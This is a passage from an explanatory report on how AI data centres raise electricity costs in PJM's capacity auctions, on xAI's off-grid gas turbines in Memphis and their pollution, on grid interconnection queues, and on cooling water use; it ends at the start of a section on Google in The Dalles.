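Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that audits PJM's markets, estimates the effect of data centres by calculating each auction's outcome with and without their forecast demand. It attributes to them $6.3 billion of the July 2026 total and nearly half of the $63.6 billion from the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). The company's president, Joseph Bowring, called the first three of those auctions "not competitive, primarily as a result of forecast demand for data centers", in a statement quoted in MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Surge as Capacity Prices Spike on Data Center Demand*.

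The best-known figure is the 76 per cent rise in the average total cost of wholesale electricity, from $77.78 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2025 to $136.53 a year later. Bloomberg's *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026) attributed the rise to "rampant demand from data centers", but the market monitor's own breakdown, in Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) for April, doesn't support that.

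| Component | Early 2025 ($ per MWh) | Early 2026 ($ per MWh) | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 54.67 | 97.56 | 73% |
| Capacity | 3.57 | 17.78 | 24% |
| Transmission | 17.86 | 18.80 | 2% |
| Other | 1.68 | 2.39 | 1% |

According to Ostrovsky, data centres contributed up to a quarter of the rise. Capacity accounted for almost exactly that share, so the figure may well include the whole increase in capacity costs. If data centres caused only half of the capacity costs, as the monitor finds for the four auctions together, their contribution through capacity would be about 15 per cent of the rise.

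The rest came mostly from energy prices in January and February 2026. Energy averaged $157 per megawatt-hour in January, up from $72 a year earlier, and $82 in February, up from $48. By March it was $40, almost the same as in March 2025. Total electricity use over the quarter had grown by only 3 per cent. Data centres run all year, so cold weather and expensive fuel seem more likely causes of a spike that ended by March. Data centres may still have made the spike worse, because in a cold week even a little extra demand can force PJM to use its most expensive plants.

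The year-on-year increase shrank during 2026. Figures for the first half of the year from Monitoring Analytics (2026) show a rise of 50 per cent, which implies that power in April, May and June cost about $90 per megawatt-hour, about 21 per cent more than a year earlier. In August, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) reported the monitor's estimate for the year so far. On a broader measure, costs had risen 46 per cent to $56.7 billion. Data centres' 9 per cent share was about $5 billion, which would be less than a third of the increase even if they had accounted for none of the costs a year earlier.

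Capacity costs will outlast the winter spike. The capacity price set in July 2024 took effect in June 2025, raising the cost of capacity from $4 to $18 per megawatt-hour in a month, and PJM has already set higher prices through May 2029. In his report on 2025, Bowring wrote that the effects on prices are "very large and are not reversible" (E&E News, *Electricity costs in PJM climbed 56% in 2025*, 2026).

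### The objection that forecasts raised the price

PJM buys capacity for the demand it expects, so a data centre can raise the auction price years before it is built, or even if it is never built. Utilities receive connection requests and pass their demand estimates to PJM. A developer who hasn't chosen a site can ask several utilities to supply the same project. PJM executives warned that the resulting forecasts had become irrational, according to Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*. In January 2026 PJM cut its forecast, though it still expected peak demand to grow by 17 per cent by 2030. It did not expect demand to pass the 2006 record of about 165 gigawatts until the summer of 2028. Capacity prices had multiplied even though peak demand had not exceeded its 2006 level.

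In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (2026), Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros conclude that errors in the study PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and of what kind, cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The auctions for June 2025 to May 2027 came to $30.8 billion. They work with SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own model of the American grid and spent six months reconstructing PJM's study. They blame PJM's supply modelling and auction design as well as its demand forecasts, so the $12 billion isn't an estimate of the cost of overcounting data centres alone.

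The strongest support for the objection came in November 2026. PJM had been planning an extra "backstop" purchase of power to cover its shortfall. Utility Dive put the target at 14.9 gigawatts in April and at roughly 9 after PJM redesigned the scheme. By autumn it was 6.8. Then utilities lowered their forecasts for large users, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that PJM might need as little as 0.63 gigawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Lower forecasts could therefore eliminate nine-tenths of a shortage that had pushed three auctions to their price cap, even if no new power plants were built.

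The demand may only be delayed, however. When PJM cut its forecast in January, Jefferies saw the change as a sign of delayed projects rather than weaker demand and still expected later auctions to fall short, according to Utility Dive. The July auction did fall short, although R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* had said it was reasonable to expect a surplus by 2027.

The objection and the monitor's findings are compatible. Monitoring Analytics measures how including data centres in PJM's forecast affects the price, and the critics say many of those data centres should not have been included. Neither explains the winter's energy prices, which depend on electricity use at the time.

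Critics of PJM often compare it with Texas, which has no capacity auction. Generators there earn money by selling energy, so a mistaken forecast has much less effect on what customers pay. Ostrovsky reports that prices in Texas rose in line with the national average, and much less than PJM's, despite substantial new demand from data centres. The comparison supports the critics' objection but does not prove it, because Texas has also added solar farms and batteries faster and had different weather. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimate that data centres still raised wholesale prices around Dallas and Fort Worth by nearly 17 per cent in 2025, according to *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026).

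### Why growing demand went with lower retail prices

Household bills have risen less than wholesale costs, which make up only 30 to 50 per cent of a bill. Boswall and his colleagues estimate that bills in the PJM area rose by about 20 per cent. But in a 2025 study, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley found that growing demand was associated with lower retail prices. They compared price changes across the states from 2019 to 2024 and used regression to separate the effect of demand from other influences, such as wildfire costs and rules on renewable energy.

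The study ends before PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. For most of the years it covers, PJM had more capacity than it needed, and a utility with idle equipment can sell more power without building much. Once that spare capacity is gone, extra demand requires new plants or raises the price paid to existing ones. Both results can therefore be right for their own periods, and the study is weak evidence that bills in PJM will fall as data centres multiply.

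Large users usually pay less per unit of electricity, so a new data centre can also lower a state's average price without lowering anyone's bill. If households use 100 units at 16 cents each and the data centre uses 25 units at 8 cents, the average drops to 14.4 cents while households pay what they paid before. Low prices may be a cause of data centre growth as well as an effect, because companies prefer to build where power is cheap.

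### Whether higher prices slowed construction

There is little sign that high prices deterred data centre developers in PJM. In November 2025, after two auctions at record prices, PJM expected its region to add as much as 30 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. It thought its share of the national total might increase, because so many of the projects had firm commitments. If the price of power had mattered much to developers, they would have been moving to cheaper regions.

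Many projects are late, but for other reasons. Kathryn Burke, who works on power projects at the insurance firm Marsh, told Arshad she expected 50 to 60 per cent of data centres to take longer than the one or two years their developers had allowed. Rob Gramlich of the consultancy Grid Strategies attributes the delays to the years of planning that new grid equipment needs and to 25 years of flat demand, during which utilities "got out of practice". Parts of PJM also face physical limits. In an emergency, for example, Dominion's area could not import as much power as it might need, according to PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026).

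Higher electricity prices take only a small share of an AI data centre's income. A data centre that draws one megawatt needs roughly one megawatt of capacity, which at $325 a day costs about $119,000 a year. The H100 chips it can run with that power earn around $10 million a year. Even at the price in PJM's simulation without a cap, capacity would take only 2 per cent of that income. If the data centre paid the full increase in wholesale costs between the first halves of 2025 and 2026 for a year, it would pay about $336,000 more, or a little over 3 per cent of its income. Chips become outdated within a few years, so an owner would lose far more by opening six months late.

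Data centres also pay only part of the cost they create. Krugman argued that regulated pricing is one reason. PJM's auction is another, because extra demand raises the price of every megawatt, even where utilities build nothing. If new data centres with a peak demand of 1,000 megawatts raised the capacity price by $10 per megawatt per day, they would pay about $119 million a year for their own capacity. Other customers, buying some 137,000 megawatts, would pay an extra $500 million a year, most of it to the owners of existing plants, and the developer's accounts would not include that amount.

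Feng and You found that data centres across four American grids paid $3.12 billion, or 38 per cent, of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025. Lower-income and rural households bore the heaviest burden.

Making data centres pay in full would give them a stronger incentive to economise on electricity. If the rise from 38 to 100 per cent applied to their entire bill, their electricity would cost about two and a half times as much, but the increase would equal only about 10 per cent of an H100's rental income. Full payment would therefore help households a lot but slow construction fairly little for AI companies with good margins.

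### Charging data centres more

The price cap was the first political response, and it weakened the price signal. It protected households from a bill that might have been $13.3 billion higher for 2028/29 alone, but it gave data centres the same discount. Later measures have tried to charge data centres separately.

Special tariffs for large users are the most developed policy response. Ohio's regulator approved one for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. For up to 12 years, new data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they say they need, even if they use less. Virginia's regulator has approved similar terms for the utility Dominion from 2027, with 14-year contracts and minimum payments for power lines and generation. Such tariffs charge customers for reserving electricity, which had been nearly free. After the Ohio decision, requests for connections to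 AEP Ohio's grid fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the withdrawn requests were probably speculative, so the tariff may have improved forecasts more than it slowed construction.

In March 2026 several of the largest AI companies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centres need. If they pay only their own bills, their demand still pushes up the auction price for everyone else, but the price need not rise if they also add supply by paying for new power plants. In June 2026 PJM began matching large users with developers of new plants, for contracts that often last ten years or more.

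Virginia's reported 2026 tax on data-centre electricity would also raise the price data centres pay for power. At an illustrative rate of one cent per kilowatt-hour, the tax would cost the owner of an H100 about $130 a year, less than 1 per cent of the chip's rental income. A tax at that rate could raise a lot of money for the state without changing many decisions about where to build.

The question of who pays has also delayed new supply. According to Power Magazine, PJM's plan for the backstop purchase would charge suppliers for any costs that large users had not covered through their own contracts, and each state would divide those costs among its customers. FERC, concerned about how the plan allocated costs, approved only part of it. PJM then postponed the sale, which it had planned to open on 30 September (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

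### Rationing and local refusals

When a cap holds the price down and supply hardly grows, someone has to ration electricity. PJM's board set out how it would do this in a January 2026 letter (PJM, 2026). New large users can get a faster connection by bringing their own new generation. Those that don't can still join the grid, but in a shortage PJM will cut them off before it calls on its emergency reserves.

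Data centres may lose little money by accepting rationed power. If one shut down for 0.25 per cent of the year, the figure in the study of spare grid capacity that Epoch AI cites, it would lose about $25,000 of income per megawatt, or about a fifth of what it pays for capacity. Companies that object are presumably more worried about interrupting service to their customers, or about shortages that last longer than the study assumes.

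A requirement that companies bring their own generation combines rationing with a price. A company can't connect on ordinary terms, whatever it offers to pay, but it can connect if it builds a power plant. Bowring's firm recommended such a requirement in August 2025, as Krugman noted, and some states now have one. Delaware was the first, in August 2026. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that in November the monitor and several states' consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its next auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. PJM went ahead and opened the bidding on 9 December, with results due on the 22nd (PJM, 2026).

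Local governments limit data centres more directly, by refusing permission to build. Some have adopted moratoria, which halt new applications for a fixed period, and others reject individual projects. Lawsuits can reverse both refusals and approvals. When Saline Township in Michigan, outside PJM's area, refused to rezone farmland for a data centre in September 2025, the developer sued, and within weeks the township settled and let the project proceed. In Prince William County, Virginia, residents sued to stop the Digital Gateway, a development the county had approved. A judge cancelled the rezoning in August 2025 because the county had not given proper notice of its hearings.

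On 3 November 2026, voters across the country rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Arshad also cites a survey from that summer in which 61 per cent of adults opposed new data centres in their area. Rising electricity bills are part of the reason for this opposition, so prices in PJM may slow AI by turning voters against data centres rather than by raising AI companies' costs. A developer that could easily afford a doubled power bill still can't build in a county that refuses permission, though it can look for another county.

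## xAI's Memphis data centre and the wait for grid power

A developer with a site and permission to build may still have to wait years for a grid connection. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced that wait in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The company avoided most of the delay by installing its own gas turbines, which provided power quickly but at a high price and with a lot of pollution.

### From an empty factory to a private power plant

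Musk was several years behind his competitors when he announced xAI in 2023, according to *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, Chow's (2025) investigation for Time magazine. To catch up, xAI converted a former Electrolux factory in an industrial part of southwest Memphis into a data centre called Colossus. According to Ostrovsky, xAI brought 140 megawatts of computing online there in 122 days.

When Colossus opened, it could draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, according to Works in Progress. That would run about 5,300 H100 chips. In August 2024 the city's utility said that xAI would have access to 50 megawatts, but the company wanted 150. A request that large also involved the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which generates power for seven states. A Memphis coalition (2024) of environmental and community groups had written to TVA's board in July to oppose the request, partly because they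 feared that supplying that much power would make the grid less reliable.

xAI went ahead with 35 gas turbines, with a combined capacity of about 422 megawatts and no air-pollution permits. In April 2025 the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of them were running. Environmentalists then took thermal images that showed heat coming from 33.

The turbines were supposed to become emergency backup once the utility had upgraded its lines. By July 2026 Colossus was drawing about 300 megawatts from TVA but still using about a dozen turbines, according to WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA’s largest coal plant for climate pollution*.

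xAI used the same method on a larger scale for its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, which gets its power from 59 turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. They can generate 1.4 gigawatts, ten times what the first data centre started with. xAI now belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and in November 2026 Mississippi's permit board upheld its permit for 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

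### Pollution that the price of power left out

Gas turbines emit nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate asthma and other lung diseases. xAI paid for its turbines and fuel but not for any harm to its neighbours' health, so it has little financial reason to reduce that harm. Economists call such harm an externality.

At Time's request, Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee compared satellite readings from before and after June 2024. Average nitrogen dioxide levels in South Memphis had risen by 3 per cent. Peak levels had risen by 79 per cent immediately around the data centre and by 9 per cent in Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood a few miles away. Fu and Sun attributed the changes to both xAI and the nearby Allen power plant, which was also running more, so their figures don't isolate the effect of xAI's turbines.

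Batbaatar and colleagues at the University of Memphis found less cause for alarm in *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*. They used the emissions xAI had reported to model how pollution would spread. They calculated that nitrogen dioxide would stay well below national standards in Boxtown and one other neighbourhood, and that fine particles would increase by about 1 per cent in an area that already exceeded the national limit. Two days of measurements in June 2025 agreed with the model.

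Both findings could be correct. Pollution can spike close to a site while the average hardly changes, and it can rise steeply without exceeding a legal limit. The neighbourhoods nearest to Colossus have no permanent air monitors to settle the question.

The Southaven plant pollutes more. It emits an estimated 4,400 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, based on xAI's data, which is more than any other facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas, according to WPLN. Scientific American reports that over four months, monitors near one resident's house recorded fine-particle levels above the federal daily standard about a third of the time, though the monitors could not measure how much came from the plant.

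*New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) reports a study that put the health damage from the planned permanent turbines at tens of millions of dollars a year. It is a press release from the Southern Environmental Law Center, whose lawyers are suing xAI. If the damage came to $50 million a year, a charge for all of it would take 0.5 per cent of the roughly $10 billion a year that a one-gigawatt data centre full of H100s could earn in rent. A charge for climate damage would be larger. The 59 turbines would emit at least 7 million tons of greenhouse gases a year if they ran all the time. An illustrative charge of $100 a ton would come to $700 million, or about 5 per cent of what 1.4 gigawatts of chips could earn.

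Charges on that scale would make xAI pay for the harm but would probably not have stopped it from building. A court order to shut down the turbines would be much more serious. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026 over turbines that it says need permits, and in November a federal court allowed the case to proceed (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*).

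### Separate queues for power plants and large users

American grids have one interconnection queue for new power plants and another for large users such as data centres. The median wait of 55 months in 2023 is for power plants, so it doesn't apply to xAI, which needed a connection as a user.

A power plant's request goes through four stages, as Works in Progress describes them.

1. The grid operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the new plant added. This study shows which lines or other equipment would be overloaded and estimates the cost of upgrading them.
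2. The developer decides whether to continue at that price. Almost 40 per cent of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point.
3. The operator works out how to connect the plant physically and gives the developer a second estimate.
4. If the developer accepts, the two sides sign an agreement and the utility starts building the upgrades.

For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to signature was 34 months. Much of the wait therefore comes before construction starts.

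Withdrawals make the wait longer for other projects. Each study assumes that earlier projects will go ahead and pay for their upgrades. If one of them drops out, the operator may have to restudy the projects behind it, and their costs can change. One 242-megawatt wind farm was already operating when its bill rose from $33.5 million to $99 million. This uncertainty encourages developers to file several requests to see which is cheapest, which leads to more withdrawals and more restudies. Operators have responded by asking for larger deposits and by studying projects in groups, so that a single withdrawal matters less, but the backlog has kept growing.

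For large users, the company that owns the local power lines usually does the study, and the rules differ from place to place. A data centre has to pass two tests, Jesse Jenkins of Princeton University explains in *For data centers, a little flexibility goes a long way* (Roberts, 2026). The lines must be able to carry enough power to it, and the region must have enough power plants to supply it at peak demand. In October 2025, data centres seeking a total of 143.5 gigawatts were waiting to connect in Texas, where record demand from all customers was 85.9 gigawatts. Some utilities report waits of 7 to 10 years for large users, according to the Duke University study *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025). The US energy secretary has told the federal regulator, FERC, to standardise these connections, Duke's Nicholas Institute reports.

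Delays in connecting power plants to the grid also affect electricity users, because a region short of generation has less power to supply. In PJM, many gigawatts of renewable projects have waited five years or more to connect. Works in Progress estimates that connecting 30 per cent of them would have made the July 2024 capacity auction 63 per cent cheaper.

### How a free queue rations by time

Regulators chose first come, first served in the early 2000s, when they worried that utilities would favour their own power plants over those of new competitors. The grid had plenty of spare capacity then, so the order of the queue didn't matter much.

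When grid capacity is scarce and a place in the queue costs next to nothing, developers request power for projects that are unlikely to be built. A developer with a one-in-ten chance of finding a customer for a site still has reason to apply, and to apply for two other sites as well. Each request lengthens the wait for everyone behind it. Because the price of a place doesn't rise with demand, the queue grows until the long wait discourages new applicants. Capacity then goes to those who applied early and can wait. A speculator loses almost nothing by waiting another year, but a company with chips on order loses a great deal, so it has the most reason to leave the queue and buy turbines.

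Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in small groups of projects that get faster studies. Projects in the regular annual group could bid, and the highest bidders would get in. Several operators already have fast tracks but choose projects by official criteria. An auction would make better use of what developers know about their own projects, such as whether neighbours are likely to object. The proposal best fits the queue for power plants, but large users could bid for faster connections in the same way.

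Requests to AEP Ohio fell by more than half after data centres had to pay for the power they reserved, which suggests that charging clears out speculative projects. But an auction can't increase the supply of equipment, so the winner could order a transformer sooner and would still have to wait for it. Transformers took less than a year to arrive in 2020 and two to five years by 2024, according to figures that Norris and colleagues cite.

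### What a year's delay costs

A one-gigawatt data centre filled with H100s would earn about $10 billion a year in rent. Based on the 2026 Epoch AI figures used earlier, its 667,000 chips would use about $670 million of grid electricity a year.

Making electricity on site usually costs more than buying it from the grid. CSIS notes that the portable generators xAI rented have far higher costs per unit than a large power plant on the grid. Suppose on-site power costs twice as much as grid power, or three times as much in a bad case.

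| One-gigawatt data centre | $ billion per year |
|---|---|
| Rental income | 10.0 |
| Grid electricity | 0.67 |
| Extra cost if on-site power costs twice as much | 0.67 |
| Extra cost if on-site power costs three times as much | 1.33 |

If the company has already bought the chips, a year without power costs it $9.3 billion in lost rent, after subtracting what it saves on electricity. That is 14 times the extra cost of on-site gas power at double the grid price, and seven times at triple. The company also loses the chips' highest-earning year, because rents tend to fall as newer chips arrive.

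The loss is smaller if the company can postpone buying its chips until the grid is ready, because that also postpones most of its costs. With a profit margin of 20 per cent, a year's delay would cost $2 billion. On-site power at double the price would still be worth buying for one year, but after three years the extra cost would have used up the $2 billion. Expensive gas is therefore easiest to justify as a temporary supply, which is how xAI first presented its turbines.

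The first Colossus needed 140 megawatts but could get only 8. At these rents, the computing that the missing 132 megawatts could power was worth about $110 million a month. Paying double for that much electricity would have added about $7 million a month. xAI mostly trains its own models instead of renting out its chips, but the rent is a fair measure of what it would have paid for the same computing elsewhere.

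### Whether every company can buy speed

xAI was fast because it could rent turbines that already existed. For later projects it also bought a power plant overseas and had it dismantled and shipped, according to Epoch AI. Other developers have tried refurbished jet engines and marine diesels, Jenkins told Roberts. Once companies have taken the spare machines, the rest have to order new ones.

CSIS found in 2025 that the big turbine makers had orders stretching past 2028. A gas plant can take as little as a year to build, but a developer who ordered equipment that year was unlikely to have the plant running before 2030. Small turbines have shorter lead times, though in a few examples from a US government report they cost over 50 per cent more than large, efficient plants. Turbine blades also need coatings made with yttrium, a metal whose export China controls.

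Gas turbine makers are expanding. GE Vernova expects to build 20 gigawatts of turbines a year by 2026 and 24 by 2028, and Siemens plans to go from 22 to more than 30 in the same years. But the United States accounts for only about 40 per cent of GE Vernova's revenue and 20 per cent of Siemens's. If it received the same shares of their turbines, it would get about 12 gigawatts a year from the two companies at their 2026 output. In March 2026 American developers and utilities were planning 85 gigawatts of new gas plants, which would take about seven years to supply at that rate. Turbines from Mitsubishi and smaller manufacturers would shorten the wait. American buyers could also shorten it by outbidding foreign buyers, who would then wait longer.

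Higher turbine prices alone would not stop a rich company. Jenkins said in March 2026 that turbines were getting more expensive. If an on-site plant costs $2,500 per kilowatt, and a one-gigawatt data centre needs 1.5 gigawatts of capacity to keep running when a turbine breaks down, the plant would cost $3.75 billion. If the price doubled, the increase would equal four and a half months of rental income. Epoch AI uses a figure of $30 billion for building a data centre of that size, so even the more expensive plant would add only a quarter to that. A smaller company that has to borrow the money could find the increase much harder to afford.

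Solar panels are easier to get than turbines. Epoch AI cites a proposal for off-grid data centres in the American Southwest that developers could build in about two years and run on solar power and batteries, with some gas as backup. Connecting a solar farm to the grid can take five to seven years. However, solar power needs a lot of land. Epoch assumes that a data centre needs about five times its own demand in solar capacity, so a one-gigawatt site would need about 150 square kilometres of panels, two and a half times the area of Manhattan. It would also need enough batteries to get through the night. In December 2025 Epoch knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data centre run mainly on solar power.

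Few companies seem to want to stay off the grid permanently. Astrid Atkinson, a former Google engineer who now runs the grid-software company Camus, told Roberts that on-site gas is less reliable than it looks, because a data centre needs spare generators and is exposed to changes in the price and delivery of gas. Utilities tell her that even supposedly off-grid projects are seeking a grid connection.

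### Fitting new data centres into the existing grid

A data centre might get a connection sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is under strain. Norris and colleagues estimated how much new demand American grids could carry on those terms. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 areas that account for 95 per cent of the country's peak, and assumed that each area could always meet its highest past demand for the season. They added constant new demand and calculated how much of it would have to be cut to stay within that limit. For example, if the seasonal record is 100 gigawatts, existing customers are using 97 and new data centres need 5, the data centres have to cut their use by 2.

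They calculated that the grid could take on the 76 gigawatts that Epoch AI cites if the new users cut their yearly energy use by 0.25 per cent. The cuts would be spread over an average of 85 hours a year, compared with 22 hours if the users switched off completely. In 88 per cent of those 85 hours, the new users would keep at least half of their power. An average cut would last 1.7 hours. If the new users gave up 1 per cent of their energy, the grid could take on 126 gigawatts.

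Norris and colleagues did not test whether power lines could deliver the electricity to any particular place, and they warn that their totals are not an accurate estimate of what the grid could take. They found room for about 3.5 gigawatts in TVA's area at the 0.25 per cent level, more than 20 times what xAI had asked for, yet Colossus, in Memphis, could at first get only 8 megawatts. A region can have plenty of power plants and still lack the lines and transformers to supply one site. But the totals could also be too low, because they leave out the reserves that grids keep above their past peaks.

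A smaller study by Camus, Princeton and the modelling company encoord did include power lines. It covered six possible sites for a 500-megawatt data centre on one utility's grid. Two sites had essentially no constraints. The others would have had to cut their use of grid power for 7, 11, 13 and 35 hours a year, mostly in stretches that batteries could cover. At sites where the cheapest plan included a gas plant, using batteries instead would cost another $1 billion to $2 billion, according to Atkinson. A data centre of that size earns about $5 billion a year, so the batteries would pay for themselves if they allowed it to open five months earlier.

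Few data centres have offered to cut their use, which is surprising given these results, since the income they would give up is tiny compared with the cost of a year's delay. Norris and colleagues give several reasons. Data centres promise their customers nearly uninterrupted service and can face penalties if they fail. Many buildings house several companies, which would have to agree on who cuts back and who gets paid. Payments for cutting use have also been small. In CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, Varun Sivaram, who runs a company that sells software for moving or slowing down computing, also blames strict uptime standards. He argues that such software can now do this without customers noticing much.

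AI data centres may be able to cut their use of grid power more easily than others, because they can pause the training of a model. But they can't postpone answers that users are waiting for, and Norris and colleagues cite an estimate that answering users takes about 60 per cent of a model's energy. Operators could switch to backup generators instead, but many burn diesel, so more frequent cuts could repeat Memphis's pollution problem in other cities.

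Operators also objected to PJM's 2025 proposal. Data centres that volunteered for power cuts in emergencies would not have had to pay for capacity, but PJM would have made the cuts compulsory if too few volunteered. According to Epoch AI, operators complained that they would get worse service than existing customers, who faced no such obligation. The objection is reasonable if the cuts are compulsory and bring nothing in return, but weaker if a data centre that accepts them can open years earlier. Even then, PJM might not have enough room, since Norris and colleagues found space for 18 gigawatts there with cuts of 0.5 per cent, and PJM expects up to 30 gigawatts of data centres by 2030.

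### A solvable cost or a binding constraint

Epoch AI sees xAI as evidence that a determined company can get power quickly if it is willing to pay, while CSIS sees it as evidence of how severe the shortage is, since a company would not otherwise pay so much for inefficient generators. CSIS's later paper *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* argues that power, not chips, now limits how quickly anyone can deploy new computing. CSIS also reported in 2025 that the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already had. If so, money had not solved the problem even for the richest buyers.

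Epoch has the better case on price, because at the rents above, almost any plausible price for electricity is worth paying to avoid a long delay. But CSIS is more convincing on quantity over the next few years, since one company's success in renting spare turbines does not mean that fifty others can do the same. According to Arshad, the insurance broker Howden estimated that if data centres kept to their present 5 per cent share of grid capacity, they would need about 110 gigawatts from other sources by 2030, though Howden thought that unlikely.

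How much this slows AI depends on whether the shortage causes a one-time delay or limits how much new power companies can get each year, which would lower the growth rate. Turbine supply looks more like a yearly limit. The plans of GE Vernova and Siemens imply that their combined output will grow by about 13 per cent a year between 2026 and 2028, while AI's power use has been doubling every year. AI companies can grow faster than turbine production for a while by buying a larger share of the turbines, since GE Vernova says that only a small portion of its orders come from data centres. After that, they would need much more solar power, flexible grid connections or some other source to keep doubling their power use.

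## Water for cooling in Oregon and for chipmaking in Taiwan

A data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and evaporating water is often the cheapest way to remove that heat. Chip factories also need water to rinse silicon wafers between manufacturing steps. Water is cheap for its weight, so hardly anyone moves it far, and a town that runs short can't buy more on a world market as a copper user can. Officials in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, and in Taiwan had to decide how much of a limited local supply technology companies should get.

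### How a data centre uses water

Cooling happens in two stages, as Han, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, a study of American data centres and the public systems that supply their water. The first carries heat away from the chips, using air or a liquid that circulates in a closed loop, and consumes almost no water. The second releases the heat outdoors and can use a lot of water or none.

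With evaporative cooling, warm water runs through a tower and some of it evaporates, which cools the rest. With dry cooling, fans blow outdoor air across sealed pipes, as in a car radiator. This saves water but uses more electricity. Many new sites use dry cooling and add evaporation only in hot weather, typically for 5 to 15 per cent of the year.

A dry cooler can't bring coolant below the outside air temperature. If air-cooled servers need coolant at 29°C and it's 35°C outside, the operator has to evaporate water or run chillers, which use a lot of electricity. Liquid-cooled AI chips tolerate coolant at around 40°C, so dry coolers can cool them for more of the year. But about a fifth of the equipment in their racks is still cooled by air and needs lower temperatures.

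Companies that advertise a closed loop are usually describing only the first stage of cooling. One technology company says its one-gigawatt site in Indiana will recirculate the same water and use no new water for most of the year, but it has reserved 8 million gallons a day for the hottest weather.

Generating electricity for American data centres consumed 211 billion gallons of water in 2023, according to an analysis cited in the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026). The data centres themselves consume 17 to 19 billion gallons a year. Most of the water power plants use is not drinking water, so they seldom compete with towns for supply.

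### Yearly totals and the hottest day

Withdrawal is all the water a user takes, and consumption is the part the user doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. American data centres consume about 75 per cent of the water they withdraw, according to Han and colleagues, while other customers of public water systems consume about 12 per cent.

Comparisons of water use can depend on whether they count water withdrawn or water consumed. In The Dalles, Google withdrew 355 million gallons in 2021 and consumed almost 275 million. Google (2023) described the amount consumed as just over half of the groundwater that a former aluminium smelter used at its peak. If the smelter's figure is for water pumped, the fair comparison is with Google's withdrawal, which was about two-thirds of the smelter's figure.

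A town can't tell from either yearly figure whether its pipes are big enough. Water engineers plan for the hottest day. They divide the highest daily use by the average to get a peaking factor, which is 1.5 to 2.5 for ordinary customers together and roughly 3 to 10 for data centres, because data centres evaporate the most water when everybody else is also using the most. Microsoft expects a site in Wisconsin to average only 23,000 gallons a day but has asked for 700,000 at the peak, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026). That is about 30 times the average, so a site that uses little water over a year can still require a new treatment plant.

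Cooling 100 megawatts of computing by evaporation takes about 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons of water a day at peak. The City of Hillsboro, near Portland, Oregon, can treat 41.7 million gallons a day and uses about 30 million on its busiest day, so it has room for several sites of that size. Most places have much less to spare. In the last national survey, from 2006, the average American water system had 0.72 million gallons a day of spare capacity, and even systems serving 100,000 to 500,000 people averaged under 4 million.

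### Why estimates of data-centre water use differ

Han and colleagues compare several ways of estimating how much water American data centres use on site.

| On-site water use (billion gallons a year) | 2024 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumed, at rates companies reported for 2024 | 19–23 | 64–115 |
| Consumed, if water per unit of computing energy falls 10% a year | 19–23 | 34–61 |
| Consumed, at Lawrence Berkeley's modelled rates | 14–17 | 51–97 |
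| Consumed, at rates another study modelled for AI data centres | 58–67 | 170–303 |
| Withdrawn, at rates companies reported for 2024 | 25–29 | 81–147 |

The estimates differ mostly because they are based on different amounts of water per kilowatt-hour. Lawrence Berkeley's model puts 2024 consumption at about 0.39 litres for each kilowatt-hour the computers use, company reports give 0.53, and the study of AI data centres gives 1.58. The company figures seem the most reliable because they come from actual operations, but they cover about 86 per cent of the computing load of the largest technology companies and only 22 per cent of the load in data centres that rent out space.

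Much of the uncertainty in forecasts of data centres' water use comes from how operators choose to cool them. The five biggest operators consume between 0.10 and 1.36 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, so a forecast depends heavily on which of them grows fastest and what kind of data centres it builds.

World estimates are harder to reconcile. The World Economic Forum's figure for 2022 is 292 million gallons a day, or 107 billion gallons a year, about four times what American data centres withdrew in 2024. Its forecast for 2030 is 164 billion a year, but Han and colleagues think the United States alone could withdraw up to 147 billion. The American share is unlikely to rise from about a quarter to nine-tenths that quickly, so the two sources probably count different uses or assume different growth.

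Even under the high American forecast, data centres would account for only 0.6 to 1.1 per cent of withdrawals from public water systems nationwide in 2030, and 4 to 7 per cent of consumption, if they used as much water per kilowatt-hour as in 2024. Any shortage would therefore be local.

### Google in The Dalles

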